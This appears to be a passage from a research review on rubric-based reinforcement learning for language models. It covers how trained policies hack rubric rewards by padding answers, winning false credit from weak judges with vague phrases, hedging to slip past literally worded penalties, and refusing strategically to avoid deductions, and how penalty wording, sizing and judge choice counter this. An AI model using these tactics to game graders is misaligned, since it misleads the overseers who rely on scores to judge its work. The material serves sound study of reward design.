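The policy had little to gain from avoiding faults. The rise in presence-based satisfaction was worth about 13.4 points out of 100 (90.2% of the weight times 14.9 points). Satisfying every absence-based criterion would have added only 4.2 points, even though the policy failed about half of those criteria at the start.

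Policies also seem to improve more on criteria that take less effort to meet. Safety disclaimers and specific statements started at similar levels, 25.6% and 21.1%. Disclaimers, which a policy can add with one stock sentence, rose by 35 percentage points, while specific statements, which require factual knowledge, rose by 13.

Ryu and colleagues found nearly the same split on the same data with a different training judge. Satisfaction of presence-based criteria rose from 20.3% to 35.3%, while satisfaction of absence-based criteria fell from 40.4% to 37.2%.

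The evidence that the imbalance in weight caused the long answers is only correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues compared eight saved versions of the policy on the same prompts. They subtracted each prompt's average so that hard prompts, which tend to have both low scores and many errors, would not distort the result. Presence-based satisfaction correlated with length at 0.53, while absence-based satisfaction did not correlate with it. However, any two quantities that rise steadily during one training run will correlate, whether or not one causes the other. The paper makes no causal claim, and it reports one training run per configuration.

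The same policy's results on HealthBench are also inconclusive. Absence-based criteria carry 22.5% of the weight in its rubrics. The overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, and the rubric-free judges preferred the untrained model on 57% of the prompts without ties. Mahmoud and colleagues describe these weaker effects as consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. But that balance cannot explain the smaller fall in the ratings, because the policy was not trained on HealthBench's rubrics and the judges never saw a rubric. A more likely reason is that the answers grew less, by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8.

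### Science, dialogue and writing

Outside medicine, the results are weaker and less consistent. With the strong judge, Mahmoud and colleagues' science policy lost 0.31 points on the overall rating and won 37.6% of comparisons with the untrained model. Ryu and colleagues' science policy won 38.6% on RubricHub prompts but only 16.1% on ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* covers four domains, with a separate policy for each. The physician criteria apply only to medicine, so this comparison uses four general criteria: whether an answer deals with the main request first, suits the user's situation, includes only helpful material without repetition, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. The last two columns of the table give the share of rubric-free comparisons that the untrained model won, counting only those in which the judge chose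 the same answer in both presentation orders.

| Domain | Appropriateness before training | Change after training | Untrained model wins, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Untrained model wins, GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The two judges reached almost opposite conclusions on science. The trained policy's answers covered more of the ResearchQA rubric criteria (62.9 against 51.8) but were full of repetition and extra material. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro was asked directly to check for unnecessary material, it passed at most 1% of the trained answers it had preferred, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained model's answers. It still judged the completeness worth the length, while GPT-5.6-luna did not. Whether this policy hacked its reward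 therefore depends on what the answers are for. They might suit a researcher compiling a survey better than a student with one question.

In dialogue, appropriateness fell but both judges still preferred the trained policy, so a lower score on these four criteria does not always mean a worse answer. Writing improved on every measure, but the paper does not establish why.

Results were mixed on multiple-choice tests, which need no judge. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, accuracy fell from 65.2% to an average of 62.6%, and all three training runs ended below the untrained model. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy rose from 41.1% to an average of 44.7%, but it fell in one of the three runs.

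### Three explanations

Each paper gives a different reason for these results, and the reasons imply different repairs.

Mahmoud and colleagues argue that a rubric writer can list the facts an answer should contain but not all the ways it can be bloated, off-topic or subtly false. The policy loses no reward for faults the rubric doesn't list. If the warfarin rubric had no penalties, answer B, with its false reassurance and its history of the drug, would score 12 out of 12, while the short, correct answer A would score only 8.

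If this explanation is right, the problem should persist with a better judge, faults the rubric doesn't list should grow more than those it does, and adding criteria for the missing faults should help. The strong-judge run supports the first prediction, although GPT-OSS-120B still made some errors. The collapse in conciseness fits the second, but the policy also got worse at respecting constraints that the rubric did list, so listing a fault may not be enough if it carries little weight.

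Mahmoud and colleagues left the third prediction for later work, and the evidence since then is mixed. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* added one criterion to every medical rubric, requiring the answer to stay in scope and suit the user, and appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2. The new criterion requires nearly the same thing as the physician criteria, so some improvement was to be expected. Ryu and colleagues added two general criteria, for necessity and correctness, and the win rate on RubricHub prompts rose only from 3.1% to 4.3%. Increasing the weight of existing absence-based criteria raised it to 8.5%.

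**Additive aggregation.** *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes reward hacking to the weighted sum, which lets points on some criteria make up for failures on others. Answer C, for example, outscores D even though C omits the warning. If this explanation is right, changing only how the verdicts are combined should change what the policy learns. Scores should also improve more on easy criteria than on demanding ones.

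The paper tested the first of these predictions by grouping the medical criteria so that several had to be met at once, without rewording them. This recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points. In science, the same change recovered fewer than 3 of the 11 lost points. The jump in safety disclaimers fits the second prediction, but Mahmoud and colleagues' data on it are correlational.

Aggregation cannot fully explain the medical loss, because about two thirds of it remained after the grouping. The fever example also involves more than compensation because, according to the paper, no criterion in the training rubrics forbids burying the decision under unrequested material.

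**Coverage without precision.** Ryu and colleagues borrow the terms recall and precision from information retrieval. Recall is the share of the wanted material that an answer contains, and precision is the share of the answer that is wanted and correct. An ordinary rubric reward almost exclusively measures recall. When the criteria are presence-based and the judge is accurate, adding a sentence can earn points but almost never loses any, even if the sentence is useless.

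Answers should keep getting longer after coverage levels off, and penalizing useless or false sentences should reverse the trend. In the medical run, recall levelled off early while precision and the win rate kept falling, which matches the first prediction. A reward that included precision raised the win rate from 3.1% to 68.0%, which matches the second.

Shortening answers does not necessarily make them more precise, because a shorter answer can contain the same proportion of filler. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* halved the maximum answer length, answers became 42% shorter but appropriateness rose only from 26.0 to 27.1. The paper's training had also deducted reward from any answer longer than 4,096 tokens, or roughly 16,000 characters of English, so a typical answer of 11,700 characters received no penalty.

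The three explanations overlap, and more than one can hold for the same policy. For example, a penalty for every useless sentence also covers many faults that no rubric author listed. Nobody has tested the three repairs against one another on the same policy and data. The results are evidence against relying on one or two extra criteria in an otherwise unchanged sum, because this produced small gains in one experiment and partial gains in the other.

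### Whether penalties fire less often after training

The most direct evidence on penalties would be how often the judge finds each fault before and after training on a rubric that subtracts points for it. None of the three experiments reports this, and a brief search in October 2026 found no other study that does.

The nearest substitute for a test of training with penalties is the HealthBench evaluation by Mahmoud and colleagues, which includes criteria with negative points. They counted a negative criterion as satisfied when the fault was absent, and grouped these criteria with others that require something to be absent. Satisfaction of the whole group barely changed, from 71.2% to 70.9%. Within it, violations of constraints rose from 26.1% to 30.6%, while failures on correctness fell from 31.5% to 26.8%. Because the policy was trained only on positive weights, these figures do not show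 whether penalties would have deterred the faults.

The science policy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is the only one in the three experiments that trained with negative weights, and its appropriateness score still fell by 11.2 points. This is only weak evidence against penalties, because the science rubrics are also shorter, averaging 7.5 criteria compared with 27 to 32 in the other domains. The penalties also may not have targeted padding. The rubrics come from Gunjal and colleagues, whose instructions for writing them define a pitfall as a common mistake or omission. Penalizing an omission pushes the policy to add content, just as a presence-based criterion does. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also clips negative scores, which can weaken penalties.

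Some newer methods must collect the relevant counts to work. *MetaRubric* (2026) regrades a sample of answers at the end of each training stage and tracks errors separately for four classes of criteria, including contraindications. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) rewrites penalties during training and can narrow one so that only clearer or more serious cases of the fault trigger it. A narrowed penalty would fire less often even if the policy had not changed, so a fair comparison has to apply the original wording to both sets of answers.

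## Writing penalties and setting their size

To write a penalty criterion, a designer chooses a fault that a judge can see in the text, words the criterion so that "true" means the fault is present, checks that the weight is negative, and decides how large it should be. A larger weight cannot fix a badly chosen fault or a badly worded criterion, and if the sign is wrong, it rewards the fault more.

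### Choosing and wording the fault

In the warfarin rubric, N1 ("Makes a false claim") requires the judge to check every statement against all it knows about medicine. A more specific wording, "States or implies that food, timing or a low dose removes the bleeding risk", gives the judge particular claims to look for. N2 ("Buries the warning in material the user did not request") depends on what the judge considers burying, while the judge can apply "More than two sentences come before the warning" just by counting sentences.

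Both rewrites also leave gaps. The narrow N1 doesn't penalize any other false claim, and the policy can avoid the new N2 by moving the history of warfarin to the end of the answer. A designer can keep a general penalty alongside a specific one, but should size them by their combined deduction, since one false claim may trigger both.

Each penalty should describe a single fault. Judges usually mark a criterion with several parts as true only if every part is true, so under the penalty "Makes a false claim and recommends ibuprofen", an answer that does only one of the two loses no points.

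A quick check is whether a blank page would trigger the criterion. If so, it describes an omission, and a policy can avoid the penalty only by adding text. Ryu and colleagues gave their judge a similar rule for sorting criteria into presence-based and absence-based ones, under which a criterion that fails because content is missing counts as presence-based. They also told the judge to read the whole answer before deciding that it is free of a fault, and to record what it had looked for. Reading the whole answer is necessary because a single sentence can prove that a fault is present but not that it is absent.

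### Polarity errors

A polarity error occurs when the wording of a criterion doesn't match the sign of its weight. The table shows the four combinations of wording and sign for one fault.

| Wording | Weight | "True" means | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that food removes the bleeding risk | −2 | Fault present | Faulty answers lose 2 points |
| Avoids claiming that food removes the bleeding risk | +2 | Fault absent | Clean answers gain 2 points |
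| Avoids claiming that food removes the bleeding risk | −2 | Fault absent | Clean answers lose 2 points |
| Claims that food removes the bleeding risk | +2 | Fault present | Faulty answers gain 2 points |

The last two rows are errors that are easy to make with the template Gunjal and colleagues gave their rubric-writing models. The template calls faults "pitfalls" and gives them a weight of −1 or −2. In the medical version, every pitfall must begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". Neither opening suits a plain false statement, such as the claim about food.

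"Does not mention" with a negative weight is logically correct, because "true" means that the answer left something out, but it makes the judge answer a negated question. If the judge finds the point in the answer and replies "true" to credit it, a good answer loses points. A title can add to the confusion by naming the desired behavior when the description names the fault. One published pitfall, about treating acidosis with sodium bicarbonate, is titled "Avoid Overcorrection Risk", but its description begins "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection".

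The example from the science dataset has the wrong sign. The question asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and a pitfall worth −1 states that the answer "must not incorrectly assume" that solubility constants for ionic compounds determine the answer. Read literally, this is true of an answer that avoids the mistake, so that answer loses a point. The positive weights total 24, so a complete and correct answer would score 23/24 and the same answer with the mistake added would score 24/24, the reverse of what the designer intended. The error changes the difference between the two scores by twice the pitfall's weight, which is two points here and would be ten with a weight of −5. Rewording the pitfall as "Assumes that solubility constants for ionic compounds determine the solubility of boric acid" fixes the error.

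These signs did not affect the training runs of Gunjal and colleagues, who used positively worded pitfalls with positive weights. But they matter to anyone who reuses the published rubrics, which contain about 42,000 pitfalls, roughly one per question. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained its science policy on the science rubrics with their negative weights. Its judge was given each criterion's weight and polarity, and was told that negative weights mark undesirable behavior and that "true" means the behavior is present.

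That instruction helps when a penalty is well worded, but it conflicts with the wording of the boric acid pitfall. As the pitfall is worded, "true" means the answer avoided the mistake, whereas under the instruction it means the answer made the mistake. If the judge resolves this conflict inconsistently across answers, the criterion adds only noise.

HealthBench and *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* also give their judges special instructions for negative criteria. In an experiment with only positive weights, Ryu and colleagues showed their judge each weight but required it to decide every verdict as if no weight were shown.

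A designer can find most polarity errors by running the judge on two short answers for each penalty, one that commits the fault and one that does not. The judge should return "true" for the first and "false" for the second.

### Charging twice for one failure

The bicarbonate rubric also counts one failure twice. One criterion awards 4 points for explaining that doctors first give only part of the calculated dose to avoid the complications of overcorrection. The pitfall deducts 1 point for not mentioning the risks of overcorrection. One sentence will usually meet the criterion and avoid the penalty, so it is worth 5 points, as much as a criterion labeled essential in the template.

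Suppose that a positive criterion pays $w$ points for mentioning something and a penalty deducts $v$ points for not mentioning it. With $m = 1$ if the answer mentions it and 0 otherwise, the two together contribute

$$w\,m - v\,(1 - m) = (w + v)\,m - v$$

The constant $-v$ is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it cancels in GRPO. The pair therefore has the same effect as one positive criterion with weight $w + v$, and the penalty only increases the reward for content. The designer may have wanted this, in which case raising the positive weight is simpler and gives the judge one fewer negated question to answer.

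A penalty adds information when an answer can fail the positive criterion without committing the penalized fault. In the warfarin rubric, an answer can warn the user (+5), say nothing about the combination (0) or falsely claim that it is safe (−2). Without the penalty, silence and false reassurance would both score 0.

### Avoiding a penalty without improving

A policy can stop triggering a penalty without giving better answers. Most of the ways it can do this, described below, are deductions from how the reward works, not observed results of training.

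The simplest is to say less. Answer E, the refusal, triggers neither warfarin penalty. Suppose that an attempt to answer earns $g$ points on average from the positive criteria, and that the judge applies a penalty of $s$ points to a share $r$ of attempts. Refusing then earns more on average when

$$r\,s > g$$

A policy that usually writes D earns 5 points for the warning. If the judge penalizes a quarter of its attempts, refusing scores higher on average only when the penalty exceeds 20 points. On a hard prompt where attempts earn only 1 point and the judge penalizes half of them, any penalty above 2 points is enough. The incentive to refuse is strongest on the questions that the policy answers worst. Clipping the reward at zero removes this incentive, but a response containing a dangerous falsehood then scores no lower than a refusal.

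RUBAS, a rubric-based method, penalizes empty reasoning traces (a trace is the working that a model writes before its answer). Without this penalty, a policy could avoid all penalties on a trace's content by leaving the trace blank. The penalty does not guarantee useful reasoning, however, because a policy could also avoid it by writing a few stock phrases.

A penalty for refusing a question that the policy should answer lowers the score of E, so the designer can set larger penalties for false claims. The designer should leave this penalty out of rubrics for prompts where refusing or admitting uncertainty is the right response.

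A policy can also avoid a penalty by hedging. Answer B claims that taking ibuprofen with food removes the bleeding risk. If the penalty reads "States that food removes the bleeding risk", the policy can write that food "may help to reduce" the risk, and a literal judge will find no match, though the user is hardly better informed. Ryu and colleagues addressed this in the prompt for their fact-checking judge. Under that prompt, a hedge such as "may" or "often" does not excuse a claim, because a careful reader will still conclude that the effect is real.

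A penalty can apply that rule by including the words "states or implies, with or without a hedge". It should not penalize hedging itself, because some medical claims are uncertain and nine of the 34 physician criteria in HealthBench concern hedging.

The policy can also commit a similar fault that nobody listed. If the rubric penalizes only the claim about food, the policy loses nothing by claiming that an antacid makes the combination safe. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured this gap by editing an untrained model's answers to clinical cases. Adding an unwarranted, high-risk medical test raised the ordinary reward by only 0.3 points out of 100, because no criterion forbade it. When each rubric also included a general criterion about scope and suitability, the same edit lowered the reward by 4.6 points. This suggests that a general criterion can cover faults the rubric's author did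 not foresee, although the test used edited answers, not a policy searching for new faults.

A drop in the number of penalties is weak evidence of improvement. The designer should also check whether answers have become shorter or vaguer and whether the model refuses more often, and should read a sample of answers for faults similar to the ones the rubric penalizes.

### How large a penalty has to be

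By the break-even rule, a penalty of $s$ points deters a fault only if $(d - f)\,s$ exceeds $G$, where $G$ is the number of points the fault gains the answer, $d$ is the share of faulty answers the judge catches, and $f$ is the share of clean answers it wrongly penalizes. The template of Gunjal and colleagues gives optional criteria 1 or 2 points, important ones 3 or 4, and essential ones 5. The table shows, for three hypothetical judges, how many points a penalty must exceed to deter a fault that gains the answer the points for one such criterion.

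| Judge | Fault gains 2 points | Fault gains 4 points | Fault gains 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect ($d$ = 1, $f$ = 0) | 2.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Good ($d$ = 0.8, $f$ = 0.1) | 2.9 | 5.7 | 7.1 |
| Weak ($d$ = 0.5, $f$ = 0.1) | 5.0 | 10.0 | 12.5 |

The template's largest penalty, 2 points, is too small in every cell, even in the first, where it breaks even. It can deter a fault that gains one point or nothing, such as a stray error in an otherwise complete answer, but not an invented fact that earns the points for an essential criterion. Penalties rarely add up to more than 2 points because the rubrics contain only about one pitfall each. The bicarbonate rubric's single pitfall is worth 1 point against 22 positive points, or less than 5% of the score.

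When Gunjal and colleagues trained with a reward that added up separate verdicts, they gave an essential criterion a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3 and an avoided pitfall 0.9. With a perfect judge, the 0.9 is enough to deter a fault that helps a response meet one important or optional criterion, but not one that helps it meet an essential criterion. Taking the published weights of −1 and −2 at face value makes penalties much weaker, relative to the positive weights, than they were in that experiment.

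To size a penalty, the designer should list the positive criteria that the fault helps an answer meet. For false claims, these are the criteria that a made-up claim can meet if it is stated confidently. For padding, they may include nearly every criterion that rewards an answer for mentioning something, so the gain can grow from a little for one sentence to a lot for several paragraphs. A single yes-or-no penalty has to outweigh the total gain.

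The penalty size also has an upper limit. As the penalty grows, false alarms take more points from clean answers, and the model has an incentive to refuse once $rs$ exceeds $g$. If no size lies between the two limits, the designer needs a better judge or a different way to combine the verdicts, such as a veto.

### Tests of heavier and added criteria

Ryu and colleagues tested heavier weights on the medical rubrics from RubricHub, where all weights are positive. As the judge graded each answer, it also chose a new weight for every absence-based criterion. The new weight could not be lower than the original, but it could be several times the highest weight in the rubric. The researchers instructed the judge to set the weight so that a violation would lose the answer at least as many points as it could gain by meeting more presence-based criteria, which is the break-even rule for a perfect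 judge. Criteria with both a presence-based and an absence-based part counted as absence-based.

In a separate run, they kept the existing weights and added two general criteria to every rubric. One required every part of the answer to be necessary, without repetition, padding or tangents. The other required every claim to be correct and supported. They report the wording of these criteria but not the weights.

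| Reward | Wins on RubricHub | Wins on HealthBench | Necessary and correct sentences | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weighted sum | 3.1% | 7.1% | 25.5% | 9,195 |
| Heavier absence-based criteria | 8.5% | 6.3% | 24.2% | 9,106 |
| Two general criteria | 4.3% | 18.5% | 27.6% | 8,457 |

The wins are from comparisons with the untrained model, judged without a rubric. Neither change came close to restoring the untrained model's precision (46.6%) or length (2,432 characters).

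The heavier weights look better on RubricHub but worse on HealthBench, where they did slightly worse than no change. Choosing between the two methods on the RubricHub win rates alone would be a mistake. Answers from training with heavier weights were only 1% shorter than those from ordinary training, and a slightly smaller share of their sentences was useful.

The general criteria improved the conciseness rating from 1.14 to 1.85 out of 7 but left factual correctness almost unchanged (3.76 against 3.77), even though one of the two criteria dealt only with factual correctness. The policy also satisfied fewer of the original absence-based criteria (34.0%) than it did after ordinary training (37.2%). In science, the same two criteria raised the win rate from 38.6% to 42.5% on RubricHub and from 16.1% to 26.6% on ResearchQA.

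*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also reweighted medical rubrics, and left appropriateness at 25.3, against 26.0 with the original weights. The answers became slightly longer, at about 12,400 characters instead of 11,700. But the experiment was mostly not a test of penalties. It kept the text of every criterion and changed these weights:

| Criteria | Share of all criteria | Change |
|---|---|---|
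| Critical | 13.5% | Weight multiplied by 3 |
| Duplicate | 11.3% | Weight set to 0 |
| Formatting | 7.2% | Weight set to 0 |
| Needless tests | 2.6% | Weight set to −1 |

Only the last row introduces a negative weight, and it affects about one criterion in 38. The result is evidence against relying on heavier weights for important content. It provides little evidence about larger penalties, and none about a penalty for padding, because the rubrics did not include one.

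In an earlier experiment, Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfalls altogether. Policies trained with and without them both scored 37.2% on a 1,000-prompt sample of HealthBench. Removing the importance labels also made little difference (38.8%). They suggest that the pitfalls may have been too vague or irrelevant to matter, because the model writing them must predict the policy's most common or serious mistakes, which is difficult. If the experiment used the same positive wording as the main runs, it tested credit for avoiding faults, not deductions for committing them. HealthBench scores also depend heavily on content, so they may not reflect a modest gain in concision.

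### Why more weight changed so little

Extra weight only strengthens criteria already in the rubric. In RubricHub's medical rubrics, the absence-based criteria mostly require the answer to respect a particular constraint or avoid errors. A policy can satisfy many of them and still write 9,000 characters, so it is unsurprising that raising their weight barely affected length.

General criteria cover the missing fault, but a yes-or-no verdict on a whole answer may not vary enough to train on. Suppose each sentence has a 70% chance of being necessary, independently of the others. A ten-sentence answer then has about a 3% chance of containing nothing unnecessary, and a strict judge would fail all 16 answers in 63% of groups. Every answer in those groups gets the same score on the criterion, so it cancels out at any weight. There is also no further penalty for adding another useless paragraph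 to an answer that has already failed.

This may explain part of the small effect that Ryu and colleagues found, though they do not report how often their general criteria passed. When they applied the same two requirements to each sentence and measured the share of sentences that met both, the win rate rose to 44.0%. That reward also combined the results with rubric coverage differently, so the change from whole answers to sentences may not explain the whole gain.

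The general criterion in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows how much the judge matters. It had a large weight, between a sixth and a third of each rubric's new total, and recovered 8.2 of the 28.1 lost points of appropriateness. The paper tested the training judge on edited versions of the untrained model's answers.

| Version of the answer | Judge marks the criterion as failed |
|---|---|
| Original | 54.0% |
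| Reworded with the same content | 56.3% |
| Key sentence deleted | 57.1% |
| Mildly inappropriate recommendation added | 80.5% |
| Rubric terms added | 81.7% |

If the original answers count as clean, $d - f$ is about 0.28 for added rubric terms, so the weight must be more than 3.6 times the gain from adding them. For a deleted key sentence, $d - f$ is only about 0.03, hardly more than for harmless rewording, so no practical weight on this criterion would protect the key advice.

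DeepSeek-V4-Pro rechecked a sample of the failures on the original answers and found 52.0% of them unwarranted. A policy trained on this criterion therefore loses points for many acceptable answers.

The added criterion reduced the incentive to pad by more than half but did not reverse it. Naming an extra item without analyzing it raised the ordinary reward by 7.3 points out of 100 and the reward with the added criterion by 3.0. This partial reduction fits the partial recovery after training.

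These experiments do not include the most direct test, which would train several policies that differ only in the size of an actual negative weight on padding or false claims, with the wording fixed. The designer would first measure $G$, $d$ and $f$ with the training judge, then choose weights on both sides of the break-even point. The reward should not clip negative scores, since clipping would hide the effect of the larger penalties. If behavior changed near the predicted size, the rule would be a useful guide. If it did not, the likely causes would be identical verdicts within groups or a judge that becomes less accurate as the policy's answers change.

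### Rewriting penalties that no longer separate answers

A well-sized penalty loses its effect when either no answer or every answer in a group triggers it. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* describes a method that uses true negative weights and, in these cases, rewrites the criterion instead of changing its weight.

For each prompt, the policy writes four answers without access to the rubric and four with access. If none of the eight triggers a penalty, a language model rewrites the penalty to catch subtler violations. If all eight trigger it, the model narrows the penalty to clear violations. The penalty's weight and sign stay the same. The judge then regrades the eight answers on the rewritten criteria only, and the method recalculates the rewards.

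For example, suppose N2 in the warfarin rubric reads "More than two sentences come before the warning". If all eight answers give the warning within the first three sentences, the stricter version might read "Any sentence comes before the warning". If all eight open with long histories of the drug, the narrower version might read "More than three paragraphs come before the warning", which would reward the answers with the shortest histories. Narrowing the penalty thus lets training reduce a habit that all the answers share, provided that some show it less than others.

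Stricter wording could also catch a policy that has learned to hedge or rephrase a fault. But the original penalty stops firing whether the policy has disguised the fault or fixed it, so the method cannot distinguish the two cases. If the fault is gone, the stricter penalty may punish harmless differences.

The rule also has a gap. If an answer written with the rubric triggers the penalty but none of the four written without the rubric does, the method leaves the wording unchanged, so the penalty still doesn't affect the comparison among those four.

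Each rewrite applies only to the current answers. When the same prompt comes up again, the method starts from the original rubric, so bad rewrites cannot accumulate over training.

The paper tests the rewriting of positive criteria and penalties together, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the penalties. For Qwen3-8B, adding only the rewriting step to ordinary rubric training raised the score on the hard subset of HealthBench from 41.9 to 46.3, but lowered the score on LLMEval-Med, a set of Chinese clinical questions, from 49.9 to 48.7. Removing the step from the full method lowered the HealthBench score by 3.8 points and the LLMEval-Med score by 1.8 points.

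If the weight stays fixed, an answer can also lose as many points for a minor fault as for the serious one it replaced. Under the strictest version of N2, an answer loses 2 points for opening with a polite greeting, the same number it would gain for naming a safer painkiller. Designers who use this method should therefore recheck a penalty's size after changing its wording.

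## Choosing a judge that sees the faults

A penalty works only if the judge notices the fault, and a positive weight works only if the judge withholds the points when the content is missing. Otherwise, the policy earns reward for work it has not done or loses none for its faults.

Either error can reverse the ranking of the warfarin answers. Answer C never warns against combining the drugs, but it suggests asking a pharmacist. If the judge counts that suggestion as the warning (P1), C gains 5 points and scores 12 out of 12, while the short, correct answer A still has 8. If the judge overlooks the false reassurance in B, B has 10 points and also beats A. False credit distorts the scores more here because P1 is worth 5 points and each penalty only 2.

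Judges also make the opposite errors, overlooking content that meets a positive criterion or reporting a fault that the answer doesn't have. These errors take points from good answers, but they don't give the policy unearned points.

### Measuring a judge's errors

A designer can measure these errors by grading the same answers with the training judge and a reference judge, then comparing their verdicts on each criterion.

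| Criterion | Training judge | Reference judge | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | True | False | False credit |
| Positive | False | True | Missed credit |
| Penalty | False | True | Missed penalty |
| Penalty | True | False | False alarm |

Designers need to count a judge's errors on positive criteria separately from its errors on penalties. A judge that marks criteria as true too readily gives false credit on positive criteria and raises false alarms on penalties. A judge biased in the policy's favor also gives false credit, but it misses penalties. A designer who tests only positive criteria can't tell these two judges apart.

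Suppose that the judge credits a positive criterion of weight $w$ in a share $t$ of the answers that meet it and a share $u$ of those that don't. Meeting the criterion then raises the expected reward by

$$(t - u)\, w$$

which is the counterpart of $(d - f)\,s$ in the break-even rule for penalties. If the errors were random, they would only weaken the incentive. But $u$ is an average, and the policy can move towards the kind of answer for which false credit is most likely.

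For example, a judge might credit P4 (warning signs of bleeding) in 2% of answers that say nothing about warning signs, 70% of answers that vaguely advise the user to "watch for problems", and 95% of answers that list the signs. The vague phrase gains 0.68 points on average and the real list 0.93, so the policy can get almost three quarters of the gain without any medical knowledge. If the untrained policy seldom writes the phrase, the average $u$ will be close to 2% and the problem will not show. The designer should repeat the measurement on newer answers during training.

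Overall agreement is a poor measure for penalties because most answers don't contain the fault. If 2% of answers make a false claim, a judge that never flags N1 agrees with an accurate reference 98% of the time but misses every false claim. The designer needs enough faulty answers to estimate $d$ separately. If the true detection rate is 80%, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points with 50 faulty answers and about 25 with 10, so the designer may have to collect or write more of them.

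Mahmoud and colleagues measured the errors of candidate judges on the untrained policy's answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. They compared each judge's verdicts with the majority verdict of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. All the criteria had positive weights, so the table shows false credit and missed credit but does not measure errors on penalties.

| Judge | False credit, medicine | Missed credit, medicine | False credit, science | Missed credit, science |
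|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 7.7% | 1.4% | 8.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 7.7% | 2.9% | 13.0% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Every judge wrongly gave credit more often than it wrongly withheld it. Ranking the judges by agreement alone would hide this. In medicine, GPT-5-mini agreed with the panel slightly more often than GPT-OSS-20B (91.0% against 90.4%) but gave about 50% more false credit.

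The percentages are shares of all verdicts, so they understate how often the judges wrongly credited criteria that the policy failed. The untrained policy satisfied about 29% of the medical rubric weight. If it met a similar share of the criteria, GPT-4o-mini credited about one in seven of the failed criteria, and Qwen3-30B-A3B credited more than half.

The reference panel also makes mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per field, again on positive criteria only. They used macro-F1, a score out of 100 that counts met and unmet criteria equally. The panel members scored 79 to 81, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts as closely as the panel members did, so when it disagrees with the panel, the panel is not necessarily right.

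### False credit grows during training

A judge's error rate on the untrained policy doesn't show whether training makes the errors more common. For this, Mahmoud and colleagues define an exploitation rate. They compare saved versions of the policy 25 training steps apart and look at the criteria that the training judge credits in the later version but not in the earlier one. The exploitation rate is the share of these newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three reference judges reject:

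$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{newly credited weight that every reference judge rejects}}{\text{all newly credited weight}}$$

If the policy gains credit for criteria worth 10 points and the panel unanimously rejects 4 of those points, the rate is 40%. The researchers measured this rate on 300 test prompts in each field.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
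| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, about two thirds of each new gain was false credit by the panel's standard. For larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, the false-credit rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The starting level is weaker evidence of hacking than the rise. Even a policy that learns nothing writes slightly different answers each time, and an unreliable judge will give some of them new false credit. However, the rate is an underestimate in another respect, because it only counts cases where all three reference judges reject the criterion and leaves out those where they disagree.

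Training with the weak judge still improved the policy, though some of the gain was later lost. In medicine, the reward calculated from the panel's verdicts rose from 0.25 to 0.38 before slipping to 0.36, while the training judge's scores kept rising almost to the end. HealthBench scores also rose and then fell under the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, going from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and then to 0.277 by step 450, a loss of about a fifth of the gain. Under the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, they reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316. Medical answers also grew more under the weak judge, by a factor of 4.1 compared with 2.8 under the strong judge.

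### Three ways to earn false credit

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain why the training judge went wrong in each of 53,447 cases from the four runs, and grouped the explanations into three types. The examples in the table are invented for the warfarin prompt.

| Failure | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full credit for part of a criterion | 36.0% | The criterion requires the bleeding risk and two warning signs, and the answer explains only the risk |
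| Credit for something implied but not stated | 34.6% | The criterion requires a warning against combining the drugs, and the answer only recommends another painkiller |
| Credit for a loosely related statement | 29.4% | The criterion requires an explanation of the bleeding risk, and the answer says that the drugs "can interact" |

In one real case, the criterion asked for at least three items with an explanation of each, but the judge accepted several relevant examples without checking how many there were or whether each was explained. The most common specific error was ignoring one of two required parts (32.9% of all cases), followed by checking only whether the answer was on topic (21.1%).

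GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as much of this false credit as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types made up nearly the same proportions for both, and those proportions changed little during training. A stronger judge therefore seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often. The similarity may partly come from the method, because GPT-5.4 wrote every explanation under an instruction to leave out the subject matter, and a smaller version of the same model sorted them.

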